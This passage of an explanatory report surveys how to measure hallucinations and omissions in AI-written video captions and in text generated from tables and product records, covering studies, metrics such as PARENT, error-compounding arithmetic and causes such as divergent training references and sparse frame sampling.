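Khedia and colleagues provide the most useful recent figures, because people corrected what the models wrote. Six models captioned 196 clips, most about ten seconds long, without the sound. For each clip, each model wrote an overview, typically of 64 to 95 words, and a separate timeline that described the clip in short windows. In August 2026, 21 trained annotators either accepted each text or corrected it and recorded what was wrong.

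| Model | Overviews accepted unchanged | Timelines with a factual error | Timelines with an important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 36.4% | 14.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8% | 32.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 19.3% |

More than a quarter of even the best model's overviews of ten-second clips needed correction. Some of these corrections addressed important omissions rather than hallucinations. About a third changed fewer than six words, though a change that small can matter if it involves a number or a "not".

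The order of the models in the table is uncertain, because the first four are too close to separate and only 4 of the 15 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B are also too close to separate on accepted overviews, but Qwen3.8-27B states more wrong facts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves more out and writes the shortest captions. A shop worried about false claims might therefore reasonably choose Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a broadcaster worried about missing events might choose Qwen3.8-27B.

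The annotators also found more errors when they read the captions in smaller pieces. They recorded factual errors in 23% of the captions when they read the overview and in 34% when they went through the timeline. The figures for camera errors, such as mistaking camera movement for subject movement, were 3% and 13%. The increase is partly because the timeline is longer and has a camera field, which forces the model to make a claim about the camera. Only one annotator corrected each caption, and the reviewer could see the corrections, so nobody knows how often two independent annotators would have agreed.

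*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two slightly older models on DREAM-1K, a benchmark that compares the events in a caption with those in a reference text. Precision is the share of the caption's events that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's events that the caption covers. Gemini 3.0 Pro had a precision of 43% and a recall of 39%. Seed 2.0 Pro had a precision of 33% and a recall of 51%, so it covered more of the reference's events but also described more that the reference didn't support. As with ARGUS, some of the unsupported events may have happened in the video.

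Neither set of caption scores includes a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, or the newest from Google. Gong and colleagues ran ARGUS only on small open systems, which had hallucination costs of 51% to 66% and omission costs of 82% to 84%. The results of Khedia and colleagues don't apply to recaps or match commentary, since nearly all of their clips were shorter than 30 seconds. A team that uses one of the newest models or describes long videos will have to measure the errors itself.

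### From sentences to whole captions

An error rate of 5% per sentence sounds low. But if each of $n$ sentences has a probability $p$ of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the probability that a caption contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For ten sentences at 5%, this gives $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. Four captions in ten would need a correction.

| Error rate per sentence | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | 20 sentences |
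|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

To keep 95% of ten-sentence captions free of errors, a model would need an error rate of about 0.5% per sentence.

Errors cluster in the same captions rather than occurring independently. If 5% of sentences contain errors, the share of ten-sentence captions with at least one error could range from 5%, if the errors all fall in the same captions, to 50%, if no two fall in the same one. Liu and Wan's captions of everyday activities averaged 3.2 sentences, and 52.7% of the sentences contained errors. If errors were independent, roughly 91% of the captions would contain at least one, but the student annotators found errors in 82.7%.

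Khedia and colleagues saw a stronger effect in the 250 captions whose timelines had exactly four windows. If errors were independent, about 78% of these timelines should have had at least one rejected window, but only 57% did. All four windows were wrong in 34 timelines, rather than the expected 4.

Khedia and colleagues give the example of a nine-second clip in which the camera moves forward over small dark balls on a white surface. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the camera first as still and then as panning to the right. If the camera were still, the balls' apparent drift could only be their own movement, so the model wrote that they rolled towards the viewer. Misreading the camera's movement led to errors in all three windows of the timeline. Errors can also cluster because some clips are hard for every model or because some annotators are strict, and the researchers couldn't separate these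 causes.

The formula is therefore better for planning than for reporting. A team that has marked whole captions can simply count the faulty ones.

Long texts can also make a score useless. Gong and colleagues used a diagnostic tool that distinguished between systems on one benchmark, but on another, with long free-form answers, it flagged hallucinations in nearly every answer. Giving the systems the right part of the video raised accuracy by about 17 points but barely changed the score. Gong and colleagues think the answers contained so many claims that the tool was almost certain to flag at least one.

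### What to report

A hallucination rate means little without an omission rate. For a shop, the omission rate could be the share of drafts that leave out a fact from a short list, such as the product's capacity. The report should also give the average number of sentences per draft and the error rate per sentence and per draft. Otherwise a model that writes five sentences will look safer than one that writes ten, even if both have the same error rate per sentence.

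Every error rate needs a confidence interval. If a team checks 60 drafts and finds no errors, the true share of faulty drafts could still be about 5%. The interval should treat each video as one observation, because sentences about the same clip are not independent. Models being compared should describe the same clips.

If a language model did the judging, the team should report the model's name and version, its instructions, and whether it saw the video or only a reference text. They should also report how often people agreed with the judge on a sample of the team's own drafts, since agreement on somebody else's benchmark isn't enough. When Khedia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro watch the clips and list the defects in each caption, its counts only weakly predicted which overviews people had rejected. It found 1.2 defects per caption in captions it had written itself and between 1.6 and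 2.5 in those by other models. Using a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the captions avoids the most obvious bias. Using two judges, as Lee and colleagues did for the 9,000 captions in NOAH, shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

An invented result for the shop might then read as follows:

Two people checked 150 drafts, each describing a different product clip, against the clip and the record. In 27 drafts (18%, 95% interval roughly 12% to 25%), at least one claim contradicted the source or had no support in it. Such claims appeared in 36 of the 900 sentences (4%). The checkers did not count praise as an error if no evidence could refute it. The capacity was missing from 45 drafts (30%).

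## Measuring errors in text written from tables and product records

Errors are easier to find in text written from a record than in text written from a video, because every value in a record has a name. To check "holds 1.7 litres" in a kettle advertisement, a program looks up the capacity field and compares the two numbers. Two editors who disagree about the claim can settle it by checking the field, whereas they might see different things in the same video frame.

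The program still has to recognise a fact when it is worded differently. "1,700 ml" and "2.2 kW" are both right for the kettle, but neither appears in its record. *TopBench* (2026), a test of how well models make predictions from tables, matches claims to text in two steps. The checker first puts numbers into one format, such as by turning "three" into 3 and reading "10 ± 2" as the range from 8 to 12. It then tests whether the text logically implies the claim. This second step accepts "skyrocketed" as a match for "increased significantly" but rejects figures that the text doesn't contain. A shop might find this too lenient, since sales can increase significantly without skyrocketing.

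### Counts, comparisons and words like "best"

Some claims depend on many records at once. Suppose the shop's catalogue lists eight kettles, four of which hold at least 1.7 litres. To check "most of our kettles hold at least 1.7 litres", a program has to find all the kettles, count the ones that qualify and apply a definition of "most". Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, use the standard one:

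$$\text{most}(R, S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

Here $R$ is the set of things the sentence is about (the eight kettles), $S$ is the set of things with the stated property, and the bars mean "number of members". Four is not more than half of eight, so the claim is false. It would become true if the shop stopped selling one of the smaller kettles, even though the other seven would be the same.

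Checking the claim "our largest kettle" requires the seller's whole catalogue, and checking "the largest kettle you can buy" requires other sellers' catalogues as well. Checking "first" requires dates, which a product record may not have. A claim that a product is "best" can be checked only if the writer says what it is best at.

Eida and colleagues tested how well models write statements about tables using words like "all", "some", "most" and "no". They had GPT-5.5 invent 100 tables on subjects such as healthcare and sport, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Four open models then wrote up to 20 statements per table. A language model wrote a short program to check each statement against the table. This model saw the column names but not the values, so it couldn't fit the program to the answer.

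Between 99.5% and 100% of each model's statements referred only to things in the table. But only 48.7% of the statements by Llama 3.1 8B were true, compared with at least 90% for the two GPT-OSS models. A checker that only looked for each name and number in the table would have passed nearly all of the false statements.

The models appear to have written the programs that checked their own statements, so Llama's low score may partly reflect faulty programs. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the verdicts for GPT-OSS-120B, the highest rate of the four. The models also chose what to claim. One sample statement is that everyone in a table has a blood pressure between 112 and 156, which a model can get right by copying the lowest and highest values in the column. GPT-OSS-20B relied more on "all" statements than GPT-OSS-120B did, which may have helped its accuracy.

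### How PARENT scores a text

Researchers often want a single score they can recompute after every change to a system. BLEU compares a text only with a reference text, which makes it unreliable when the reference mentions facts that the record lacks. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) proposed PARENT, a metric that also gives credit for words found in the record.

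BLEU can score a false text above a correct one, as in an example based on a table about the musician Michael Dahlquist. The reference text describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table doesn't name the band. A text that wrongly puts him in the Grateful Dead gets a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that correctly calls him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, gets 0.73. PARENT scores the correct text higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.76 for the false one.

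The metric works on n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. In its simpler version, each n-gram $g$ receives a value $w(g)$, the share of its words that occur anywhere in the record, including the field names. The precision for n-grams of length $n$ is then

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G_n} \left[\Pr(g \in R_n) + \Pr(g \notin R_n)\,w(g)\right]\#_{G_n}(g)}{\sum_{g \in G_n} \#_{G_n}(g)}$$

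where $G_n$ and $R_n$ are the n-grams of the generated text and the reference, and $\#_{G_n}(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the generated text. $\Pr(g \in R_n)$ is the share of those occurrences that the reference can match. If every n-gram occurs only once, as in the example below, this share is either 1 or 0. An n-gram in the reference therefore earns 1, and any other n-gram earns $w(g)$.

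Take the record of the steel-coloured kettle (capacity, 1.7 litres; power, 2,200 W; colour, steel) and suppose that the reference text is "A steel kettle for busy families". A model writes "A steel kettle holds 1.7 litres". The single words score as follows:

| Word | In the reference | In the record | Credit in PARENT | Credit in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| steel | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
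| kettle | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| holds | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| litres | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The precision for single words is 5/6, or 0.83, in PARENT and 3/6, or 0.50, in BLEU. For longer n-grams, PARENT can also give partial credit. "Holds 1.7" isn't in the reference, but one of its two words is in the record, so it earns 0.5. The precisions for two, three and four words come to 0.70, 0.58 and 0.42. PARENT combines the four values by taking their geometric mean:

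$$E_p = (0.83 \times 0.70 \times 0.58 \times 0.42)^{1/4} \approx 0.61$$

BLEU's precisions for the same lengths are 0.40, 0.25 and 0. The last of these makes the geometric mean zero, for a sentence with no error in it. (In practice, researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, which avoids such extreme results.)

PARENT also measures recall, so that a text with very little information can't get a high score. One part of the recall checks how much of each field's value appears in the text. The example includes the capacity and the colour but not the power, so it scores 2/3 on this part. The other part compares the text with the reference and gives less weight to reference words that the record doesn't support. PARENT then combines precision and recall into an F-score, a kind of average that is high only if both are high.

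This version of PARENT ignores which field a word comes from, so it gives "A steel kettle holds 2,200 litres" the same score as the correct sentence. The precision is the same because "2,200" also occurs in the record, in the power field. The recall is the same because the sentence no longer matches half of the capacity value but now matches half of the power value.

PARENT has two other weaknesses that matter for advertising. First, it doesn't handle paraphrase, as Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge, so "holds" earns no credit even though it correctly expresses the field "capacity". Second, they give full credit to anything in the reference because they consider a system unlikely to invent the same extra detail as the person who wrote it. That is reasonable for a band's name but less safe for "for busy families", a stock phrase that a model could easily produce by itself.

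Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT on texts that 16 models had generated from 1,100 tables about people. Its scores matched human preferences better than BLEU's did. Those preferences reflected natural wording and informativeness as well as faithfulness. PARENT can therefore help a team that has reference texts choose between two versions of a system, but it can't give an error rate or identify which words to change.

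### Errors in basketball reports

Counting errors by hand shows much more clearly how accurate a text is. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) did this for 21 basketball reports, which averaged 289 words. Three neural networks generated the reports from game statistics like those in RotoWire, a dataset that pairs such statistics with journalists' reports. Three crowd workers who followed basketball marked and classified each error, and the researchers kept the majority opinion.

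The workers found 418 errors, about 20 per report, or one every 14 or 15 words.

| Type | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | A half-time score of 59–42 that was really 46–52 |
| Wrong name | 105 | "Monday" for a game played on a Wednesday |
| Wrong word | 80 | "Leading" for a player who wasn't his team's top scorer |
| Misleading context | 19 | Wording that puts a player in the opposing team |
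| Not checkable | 6 | A player's scoring average at that point in the season |
| Other | 3 | |
| No majority for any type | 21 | |

Thomson and Reiter thought that published reports should average less than one error each, and preferably only one in every ten reports. The systems they tested predate today's language models, so the error rates are out of date, but the types of error are still worth checking for. Many of the mistakes involved facts that combine several fields. For example, a "double-double" means that a player reached double figures in exactly two of five categories, such as points and rebounds, and the systems almost always used the term incorrectly.

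Even errors in text written from a table can be hard to count. If a report gives one player's 30 points and 6 rebounds to another player, a checker could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told their workers to choose the marking with the fewest errors. In 117 of the 418 cases, one of the three workers had marked nothing, usually, it seems, because that worker had missed the error. A team that has only one person check each draft will probably undercount errors.

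Their rule for unsupported facts differs from the one suggested for the shop. They judged factuality rather than faithfulness, so they did not count an error if a system invented a team's next opponent and happened to be right. They chose this rule because they thought it fitted what readers want. It works for sport, where anyone can look up the fixture list, but less well for product features.

The same study tested an automatic metric that many researchers had trusted. The metric extracts facts from a text, such as a player's points, and looks them up in the data. Earlier papers had reported scores above 90% with it. But it found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names that the workers had marked, and it couldn't detect the other types of error. It also missed false half-time scores because the data gave points by quarter and the metric didn't add the first two quarters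 together.

### Recent results for language models

Large language models can write from a record without training on that task. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Kasner and Dušek reported in 2024 that 76% to 86% of the texts by several open models with 7 billion parameters contained at least one error. The models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral and are now several generations old, had written about phones, ice hockey games, weather forecasts, health statistics and general facts.

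The 2026 study repeats the test with larger models and shows how a team can measure errors without reference texts. It uses 100 test records from each of the five subjects. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro independently count the errors in each text, and the reported error rate is the average of their counts. A separate check measures how much of the record each text covers, so that a model can't get a better score by writing less. The records vary a good deal in difficulty. An entry of general facts averages 122 tokens, while a weather record averages about 3,300 and contains far more numbers that a model could confuse.

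*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) reports much lower error rates for models that explore a database and write down their findings, called insights. Its three databases contain company filings, behavioural data from phones and wearable devices, and hospital records.

| Model | Company filings | Behavioural data | Hospital records | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
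| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.9% | 0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.6% | 5.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 7.7% | 0% | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 8.0% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |

In this table, the researchers counted only insights that were true but that the model could not have derived from the data it had looked at. For the kettle, the equivalent is the true but unsupported "switches off automatically". False insights lowered a model's accuracy score instead, so the table does not show that GPT-5.2 gets 99% of its facts right.

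The samples also seem to have been small. One bad insight among 35 would produce the 2.9% for GPT-5.2 on hospital records, which accounts for its entire average. The differences between the models at the top of the table therefore mean very little.

### Property listings and advertisements

Like the kettle advertisement, a property listing has to persuade a buyer and still match a few exact fields. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes AI Realtor, a system that writes listings for homes in Chicago. A small neural network first predicts from the record which selling points, such as a bright room, are plausible for a home. The system then favours those that match the buyer's preferences or are rare among similar homes, and GPT-4o writes the text.

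To measure errors, Yang divides the facts into hard and soft attributes. Hard attributes have to be exactly right, and include the price, the living area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Soft attributes, such as the address and a list of highlights like "lake views", only have to be roughly right. GPT-4o extracts the values from each listing for comparison with the record. The score for hard attributes is

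$$\text{Faithful}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{\text{number of hard attributes stated correctly}}{\text{number of hard attributes mentioned}}$$

A listing that gives the right price and number of bedrooms but the wrong living area scores 2/3. Leaving out the bathrooms doesn't lower the score. For soft attributes, GPT-4o rates each match from 0 to 10 instead of judging it yes or no.

By this check, AI Realtor's listings were mostly faithful on both kinds of attribute. Listings by human estate agents and by a model fine-tuned on human-written listings had more errors. Three graduate students repeated the check by hand and also found AI Realtor more faithful than the estate agents on hard attributes, but about equally faithful on soft ones. GPT-4o ranked the systems much as the students did on hard attributes but not on soft ones. The students also agreed with each other less about soft attributes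 (kappa 0.58) than about hard ones (0.74), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The poor result for the estate agents is partly due to rounding. One listing offered "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft", which is vague rather than false, and Yang accepts that calling it a hallucination is debatable. GPT-4o tended to copy such numbers exactly from the record. The fine-tuned model seemed to have lost this tendency through training on human-written listings. Yang inferred this from reading examples and did not test it separately, but it is a concern for a shop that plans to train a model on its old catalogue.

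About 100 people compared pairs of descriptions, and they usually preferred AI Realtor's more accurate listings to those written by estate agents. AI Realtor earned a rating of 1,318 against the agents' 947 on a scale like the one used for chess players, which corresponds to winning about nine comparisons in ten. Some of the advantage came from tailoring the text to each buyer, which the estate agents couldn't do. A version without tailoring scored 1,151, enough to win about three in four comparisons against the agents' descriptions.

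However, the faithfulness score can miss many errors because it covers only the attributes on the list. One of AI Realtor's listings advertised a $110,000 flat as having "proactive security measures", and none of the four hard attributes could confirm or refute that. An equivalent score for the kettle would check the capacity and the power but ignore "dishwasher safe". The network that proposes selling points also makes mistakes, and its predictions matched labels taken from human-written listings only 69% of the time.

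Comparisons caused a different problem. One listing ranked a flat in the top 2% in Chicago for amenities, which nobody could check without data on the other homes. A study participant called the claim nonsense. Even if the calculation was right, the buyer could not tell what the ranking meant.

Wei and colleagues (2022) reported that roughly 5% to 10% of generated advertising texts contained hallucinations. Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) cite this estimate in *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, a survey of systems that write search advertisements, banners and slogans. Typical invented claims include "free shipping" and "official site", which attract clicks but may not be true of the advertiser. The estimate predates current models and is of historical interest only.

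### Why these rates don't compare with those for video

Comparing the 5% to 10% for advertisements with Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination cost of 41% on ARGUS can't establish that writing from records is several times safer than writing from video, although it may be.

Length alone could explain much of the gap. Wei and colleagues counted texts with at least one error, and advertisements are short. If 7.5% of two-sentence advertisements contain an error, and errors are independent, then a ten-sentence text with the same density of errors has a

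$$1 - (1 - 0.075)^5 \approx 32\%$$

chance of containing at least one. The ARGUS cost, by contrast, isn't a share of texts.

The standard of comparison also differs. A checker can compare product copy with the record the model received, whereas ARGUS counts some true details as errors because the human caption omits them, which makes the video rates look worse than they are. AI Realtor's score excludes any claim that has no matching field, which makes the rates for records look better.

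A shop can compare error rates for video and records more fairly with its own drafts, since each draft uses both a clip and a record. Checkers label every claim under the same rules and note which source, if any, should support it. Suppose 100 drafts contain 300 claims about facts in the record, of which 6 are wrong, and 200 claims about events in the clip, of which 20 are wrong. The error rates are then 2% and 10%, for the same model, products and unit of counting. Claims that neither the clip nor the record covers, such as "dishwasher safe", need a separate count, because adding them to either group would hide that the model had no source for them.

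## Finding out why a system makes things up

An error rate measures how often the shop's drafts go wrong but doesn't show what to change. Suppose the drafts for the steel-coloured kettle keep saying that it "boils in under three minutes". The model may have learned the phrase from old catalogue texts that gave boiling times missing from their product records. The clip may show a timer only between two sampled frames, so the model misses it. The clip may also cut from switching on to pouring, and the model may fill the gap with a quick boil. A caption on the screen may give the time as three minutes. Or the brief may ask for 200 words about a product with only three recorded facts. The shop needs to know the cause before it pays for a fix, because cleaning the catalogue texts won't help if the claim comes from a caption.

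Changing one part of the input at a time and seeing whether the error goes away is a better way to find its cause than asking the model. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, a benchmark of 9,800 questions about videos, asked eight open models how confident they were in their answers to questions that require outside knowledge. Of 888 wrong answers, about 90% came with a stated confidence of at least 70%.

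### Reference texts that say more than the source

Models trained on pairs of sources and reference texts also learn the patterns in those texts. Researchers use the term "divergence" when a reference text contains information that its source lacks. Dhingra and colleagues describe this as a hallucination in the reference text itself.

The 583,000 training pairs in the WikiBio dataset match tables about people with sentences from Wikipedia, which serve as the references. Three workers judged each pair in a sample, and by majority vote 62% of the references included something that the table didn't support. The workers' agreement was only fair (kappa 0.30) because they differed over what a reader can reasonably infer from a table, so stricter or more lenient rules would give a different figure. Other workers, who were told to count unsupported facts against a text, compared texts side by side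 and rated the output of the best type of model above the human-written references.

Next-word training turns divergence into a habit of the model. For each word in a reference text, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. It then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Suppose that 40% of the references for a certain kind of table add a nationality ("was an American drummer"), that the rest don't ("was a drummer"), and that nothing in the tables indicates which will do so. If the model adds a nationality with probability $p$, the average penalty at this point in the text is

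$$L(p) = -0.4 \ln p - 0.6 \ln (1-p).$$

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{0.4}{p} = \frac{0.6}{1-p}, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.4.$$

The best-fitting model therefore adds a nationality 40% of the time, as the references do, with an average penalty of 0.67. A model that added one only 1% of the time would have an average penalty of 1.85, and further training would raise its rate towards 40%.

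The model also has to choose a nationality. Suppose that "American" appears in 70% of the references that add one, "British" in 20% and "Canadian" in 10%, again with no clue in the table. A model that picks at random in those proportions is right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$. About 18% of all its texts would give a false nationality, and another 22% would give a correct one that the table doesn't support. In practice, fewer would be false, because names and birthplaces offer some clues. If the model instead always took the likelier option, it would never add a nationality if 40% of the references did, but would always add one if 60% did.

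Removing divergence doesn't remove all the errors. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) started from Wikipedia sentences that a program had matched with tables. In about 30% of the matches, the table supported no part of the sentence. Annotators set those aside and deleted the unsupported phrases from the others. For example, they cut "After winning the German under-23 100 m title" from a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker because her table didn't support it. The deletions shortened the average sentence from 26.6 tokens to 15.9.

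In a later check, judges found 93.6% of the cleaned references faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the texts by two versions of the best model, which were trained on such references. One text gave the 1956 motorcycle racing season eight grand prix races instead of six. These models are far behind today's, so the rates are out of date. The comparison is still informative because, if the models had only copied the faults of their references, about 6% of their texts would have been unfaithful, rather than about a quarter.

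The two versions differed only in their earlier, general training. One was trained on books alone, and the other was also trained on Wikipedia, including the uncleaned originals of the test sentences. On tables with unfamiliar column headings, 74.2% of the texts from the books-only version were faithful, compared with 66.6% from the other. General training may therefore also introduce divergence, and a shop can't clean the data used for it.

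For video, the clearest measurement concerns speech transcripts. *HowTo100M* (2019) presents a dataset of 136 million short clips from instructional YouTube videos, each paired with whatever the narrator said at the time. It reports a check of 400 random pairs, in which at least one object or action from the transcript was visible in 51% of the clips. Even that figure overstates how well the transcripts match the clips, since a single visible object was enough to count.

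Narrators mention things they don't show. In an example from *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022), the narrator says "select the correct program", but the clip doesn't show anyone doing it. Narrators also mention things before or after showing them, and *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (2022) notes that the transcripts' timestamps often don't match the scene. But researchers built HowTo100M mainly to teach models which clips and texts belong together, so the 51% doesn't measure how much of the mismatch ends up in captions.

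Many newer training captions come from other models, whose mistakes then become the next model's targets. *GLaVE-Cap* (2025) describes a system that produces detailed captions in several steps, and argues that the main risk lies in the step that extracts details from selected frames. The later steps only rewrite text, and the language models that perform them had hallucination rates of 1.5% and 4.3% on a separate text-only test. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many errors the finished captions contain. Comparable figures for human-written captions are also hard to find.

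Without such figures, it is easy to blame divergence for too much. In examples from *ProCap* (2026), Gemini named a particular footballer in a clip of an ordinary match and the militant group Boko Haram in another clip, although nothing visible identified either. Gemini may have learned to do this from captions that name people in the same way, or it may have recognised the footage. We can't tell which from the examples.

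A shop can test for divergence by comparing how often its old catalogue texts and the new drafts state facts that the record lacks. If about 40% of each give a boiling time that isn't in the record, the catalogue is the likely cause. The decisive test is to retrain the model on cleaned texts and see whether the drafts change. A shop that uses a ready-made model can't do that, but it can clean or remove the sample advertisements in its prompt and compare the drafts from before and after.

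### Evidence that never reaches the model

If a program takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a 60-second clip, the frames are 3.75 seconds apart. Let $g$ be this gap and $d$ the length of an event. If the event is shorter than the gap and could start at any moment with equal probability, the chance that no frame shows it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = 1 - \frac{d}{g} = 1 - \frac{1}{3.75} \approx 0.73$$

for an event that lasts one second.

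| Frames from a 60-second clip | Gap | Half-second event missed | One-second event missed | Two-second event missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.75 s | 87% | 73% | 47% |
| 32 | 1.88 s | 73% | 47% | 0% |
| 60 | 1 s | 50% | 0% | 0% |

One frame may not be enough to identify an event. A frame showing a finger on a kettle's switch doesn't show whether the person is turning it on or off, and an event shorter than the gap between sampled frames never appears in more than one.

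When an event falls between frames, the model either omits it or guesses. The guess is often right. If one frame shows a full kettle and the next shows hot water going into a mug, "she switches it on" is very likely to be correct. A system can therefore look accurate on ordinary clips but fail on clips where something unusual happens, such as a kettle switching itself off too early.

More evidence can disappear after sampling. In their survey, Huang and colleagues attribute many errors about motion to encoders designed for still pictures and to components that lose the movement between frames when merging their features. This is their reading of other researchers' work, and they did not test it experimentally.

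Facts can also be missing from records, where the effect is easier to see. Parikh and colleagues compared a model that received the relevant table cells and the page and section titles with one that received only the cells. For one table, the first model correctly wrote that Pillarella appeared as Tommy in the 2012 film *Pizza Bagel*. The second gave the role to "Harris", apparently because the actor's name was only in the titles and the model made one up. But when the model received the titles and the entire table, it wrote "Groff", which shows that a model may not use a fact even when it is supplied.

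Replacing one of the model's input frames with a frame that shows the event tests whether an error came from missing evidence. If the error disappears, the model had lacked the evidence, and if the error remains, the model misread or ignored it. Adding frames is harder to interpret as a test because it also gives the model a longer input to handle. In the ARGUS tests, extra frames reduced omissions more reliably than hallucinations.

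### A pull towards a coherent story

Some errors seem to come from a model's tendency to make the events in a video fit together. Lee and colleagues call this tendency a narrative prior, and in November 2025 they published NOAH to measure it. They give two examples from the open model BLIP-3-Video's descriptions of commercials. In a resort commercial, the model invented an event that linked two unrelated scenes. In a vacuum cleaner commercial, it left out a shot of a noise meter that interrupted the cleaning.

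NOAH uses 1,000 videos with at least four separate events each, and inserts a clip from a different video into them. The clip is very similar, moderately similar or very different to the main video, and it goes at the start, in the middle or at the end. The nine combinations produced 9,000 composite videos with an average length of 199 seconds. A language model then split each caption into events and compared them with a list of what the video contained. Besides the two hallucination rates from the earlier section on video, NOAH measures how often captions omit the original events and how often they omit the inserted one.

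| Model | Captions with a hallucinated event | Hallucinated events | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67% | 22% | 37% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71% | 25% | 39% | 34% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71% | 28% | 48% | 44% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 77% | 52% | 78% | 86% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates are high, but they don't show that a preference for coherent stories caused the errors. The models also received different numbers of frames, 8 for the last two and 128 for the others.

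Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the insertion by giving three open models eight frames of a video, and then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. The share of hallucinated events rose by between 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points. The increase is small, and some of it may reflect how hard it is to describe a strange scene from one frame. The models also omitted the inserted event more often than when they saw the clip alone, by up to 15 percentage points. But they saw eight frames of the clip when it was alone and only one after the insertion, so a shortage of evidence could explain that difference too. Two of the three models omitted fewer of the original events after the insertion.

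The results with different numbers of frames are more revealing. When Lee and colleagues cut the input of mPLUG-Owl3 from 64 frames to 8, its share of hallucinated events rose from 22% to 37%, and it omitted 57% of the inserted events instead of 34%. Much of this model's trouble came from missing evidence. LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted about three quarters of the inserted events whether it received 8 frames or 64. More frames evidently didn't help it, and one plausible explanation is that it favours the main story.

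Another test is based on a psychology experiment, published in 2011, in which people watched videos with a moment of contact removed, such as a foot striking a ball. Many viewers later reported having seen the contact, especially if the next shot showed its consequences. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models, using 20 videos of everyday activities. They showed each model a frame of the contact and asked whether it had appeared in the video.

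Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly said yes to 67% of the frames that the researchers had cut, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 37%. Gemini looks much worse, but it was also more likely to say yes when the frame really had appeared (83%, against 57% for Qwen). A standard measure separates the ability to tell the two cases apart from a general tendency to say yes:

$$d' = z(\text{correct yes rate}) - z(\text{false yes rate})$$

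Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and a $d'$ of zero means guessing. Both models scored 0.51, so they were equally poor at the task, and Gemini just answered yes more often.

If the models were completing a story, they should have made this mistake more often when the following footage implied the contact than when it was unrelated. Chakraborty and colleagues found only part of this pattern in Gemini and none of it in Qwen. With so few videos, neither result is firm. The test shows that models report moments they didn't see, but it gives little support to the idea that they do so to complete a story.

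Changing the order of events is another way to test the idea. Yang and colleagues chose questions whose answers depend on order, shuffled or reversed the frames, and counted how often a model changed an answer that had been right for the original video. A model that bases its answers on the video should change them nearly every time. On questions about what the video shows, Gemini 3 Flash changed 54% of them, GPT-5.1 changed 32%, and the 12 open models changed between 1% and 27%. On questions that depend on outside knowledge, such as whether the steps of a repair came in a sensible order, eight of the open models never changed a correct answer. They may have relied on how repairs usually go or answered yes to every question of this kind.

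The shop could edit its clip so that pouring comes before filling. If the draft still says "fill it, press the switch and pour", the model has taken the order from how people normally use kettles.

### Words that override the picture

Product clips often have text on the screen. A clip from an old campaign might show the words "Boils in 60 seconds!" over a different kettle. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how far models rely on such text when the picture contradicts it.

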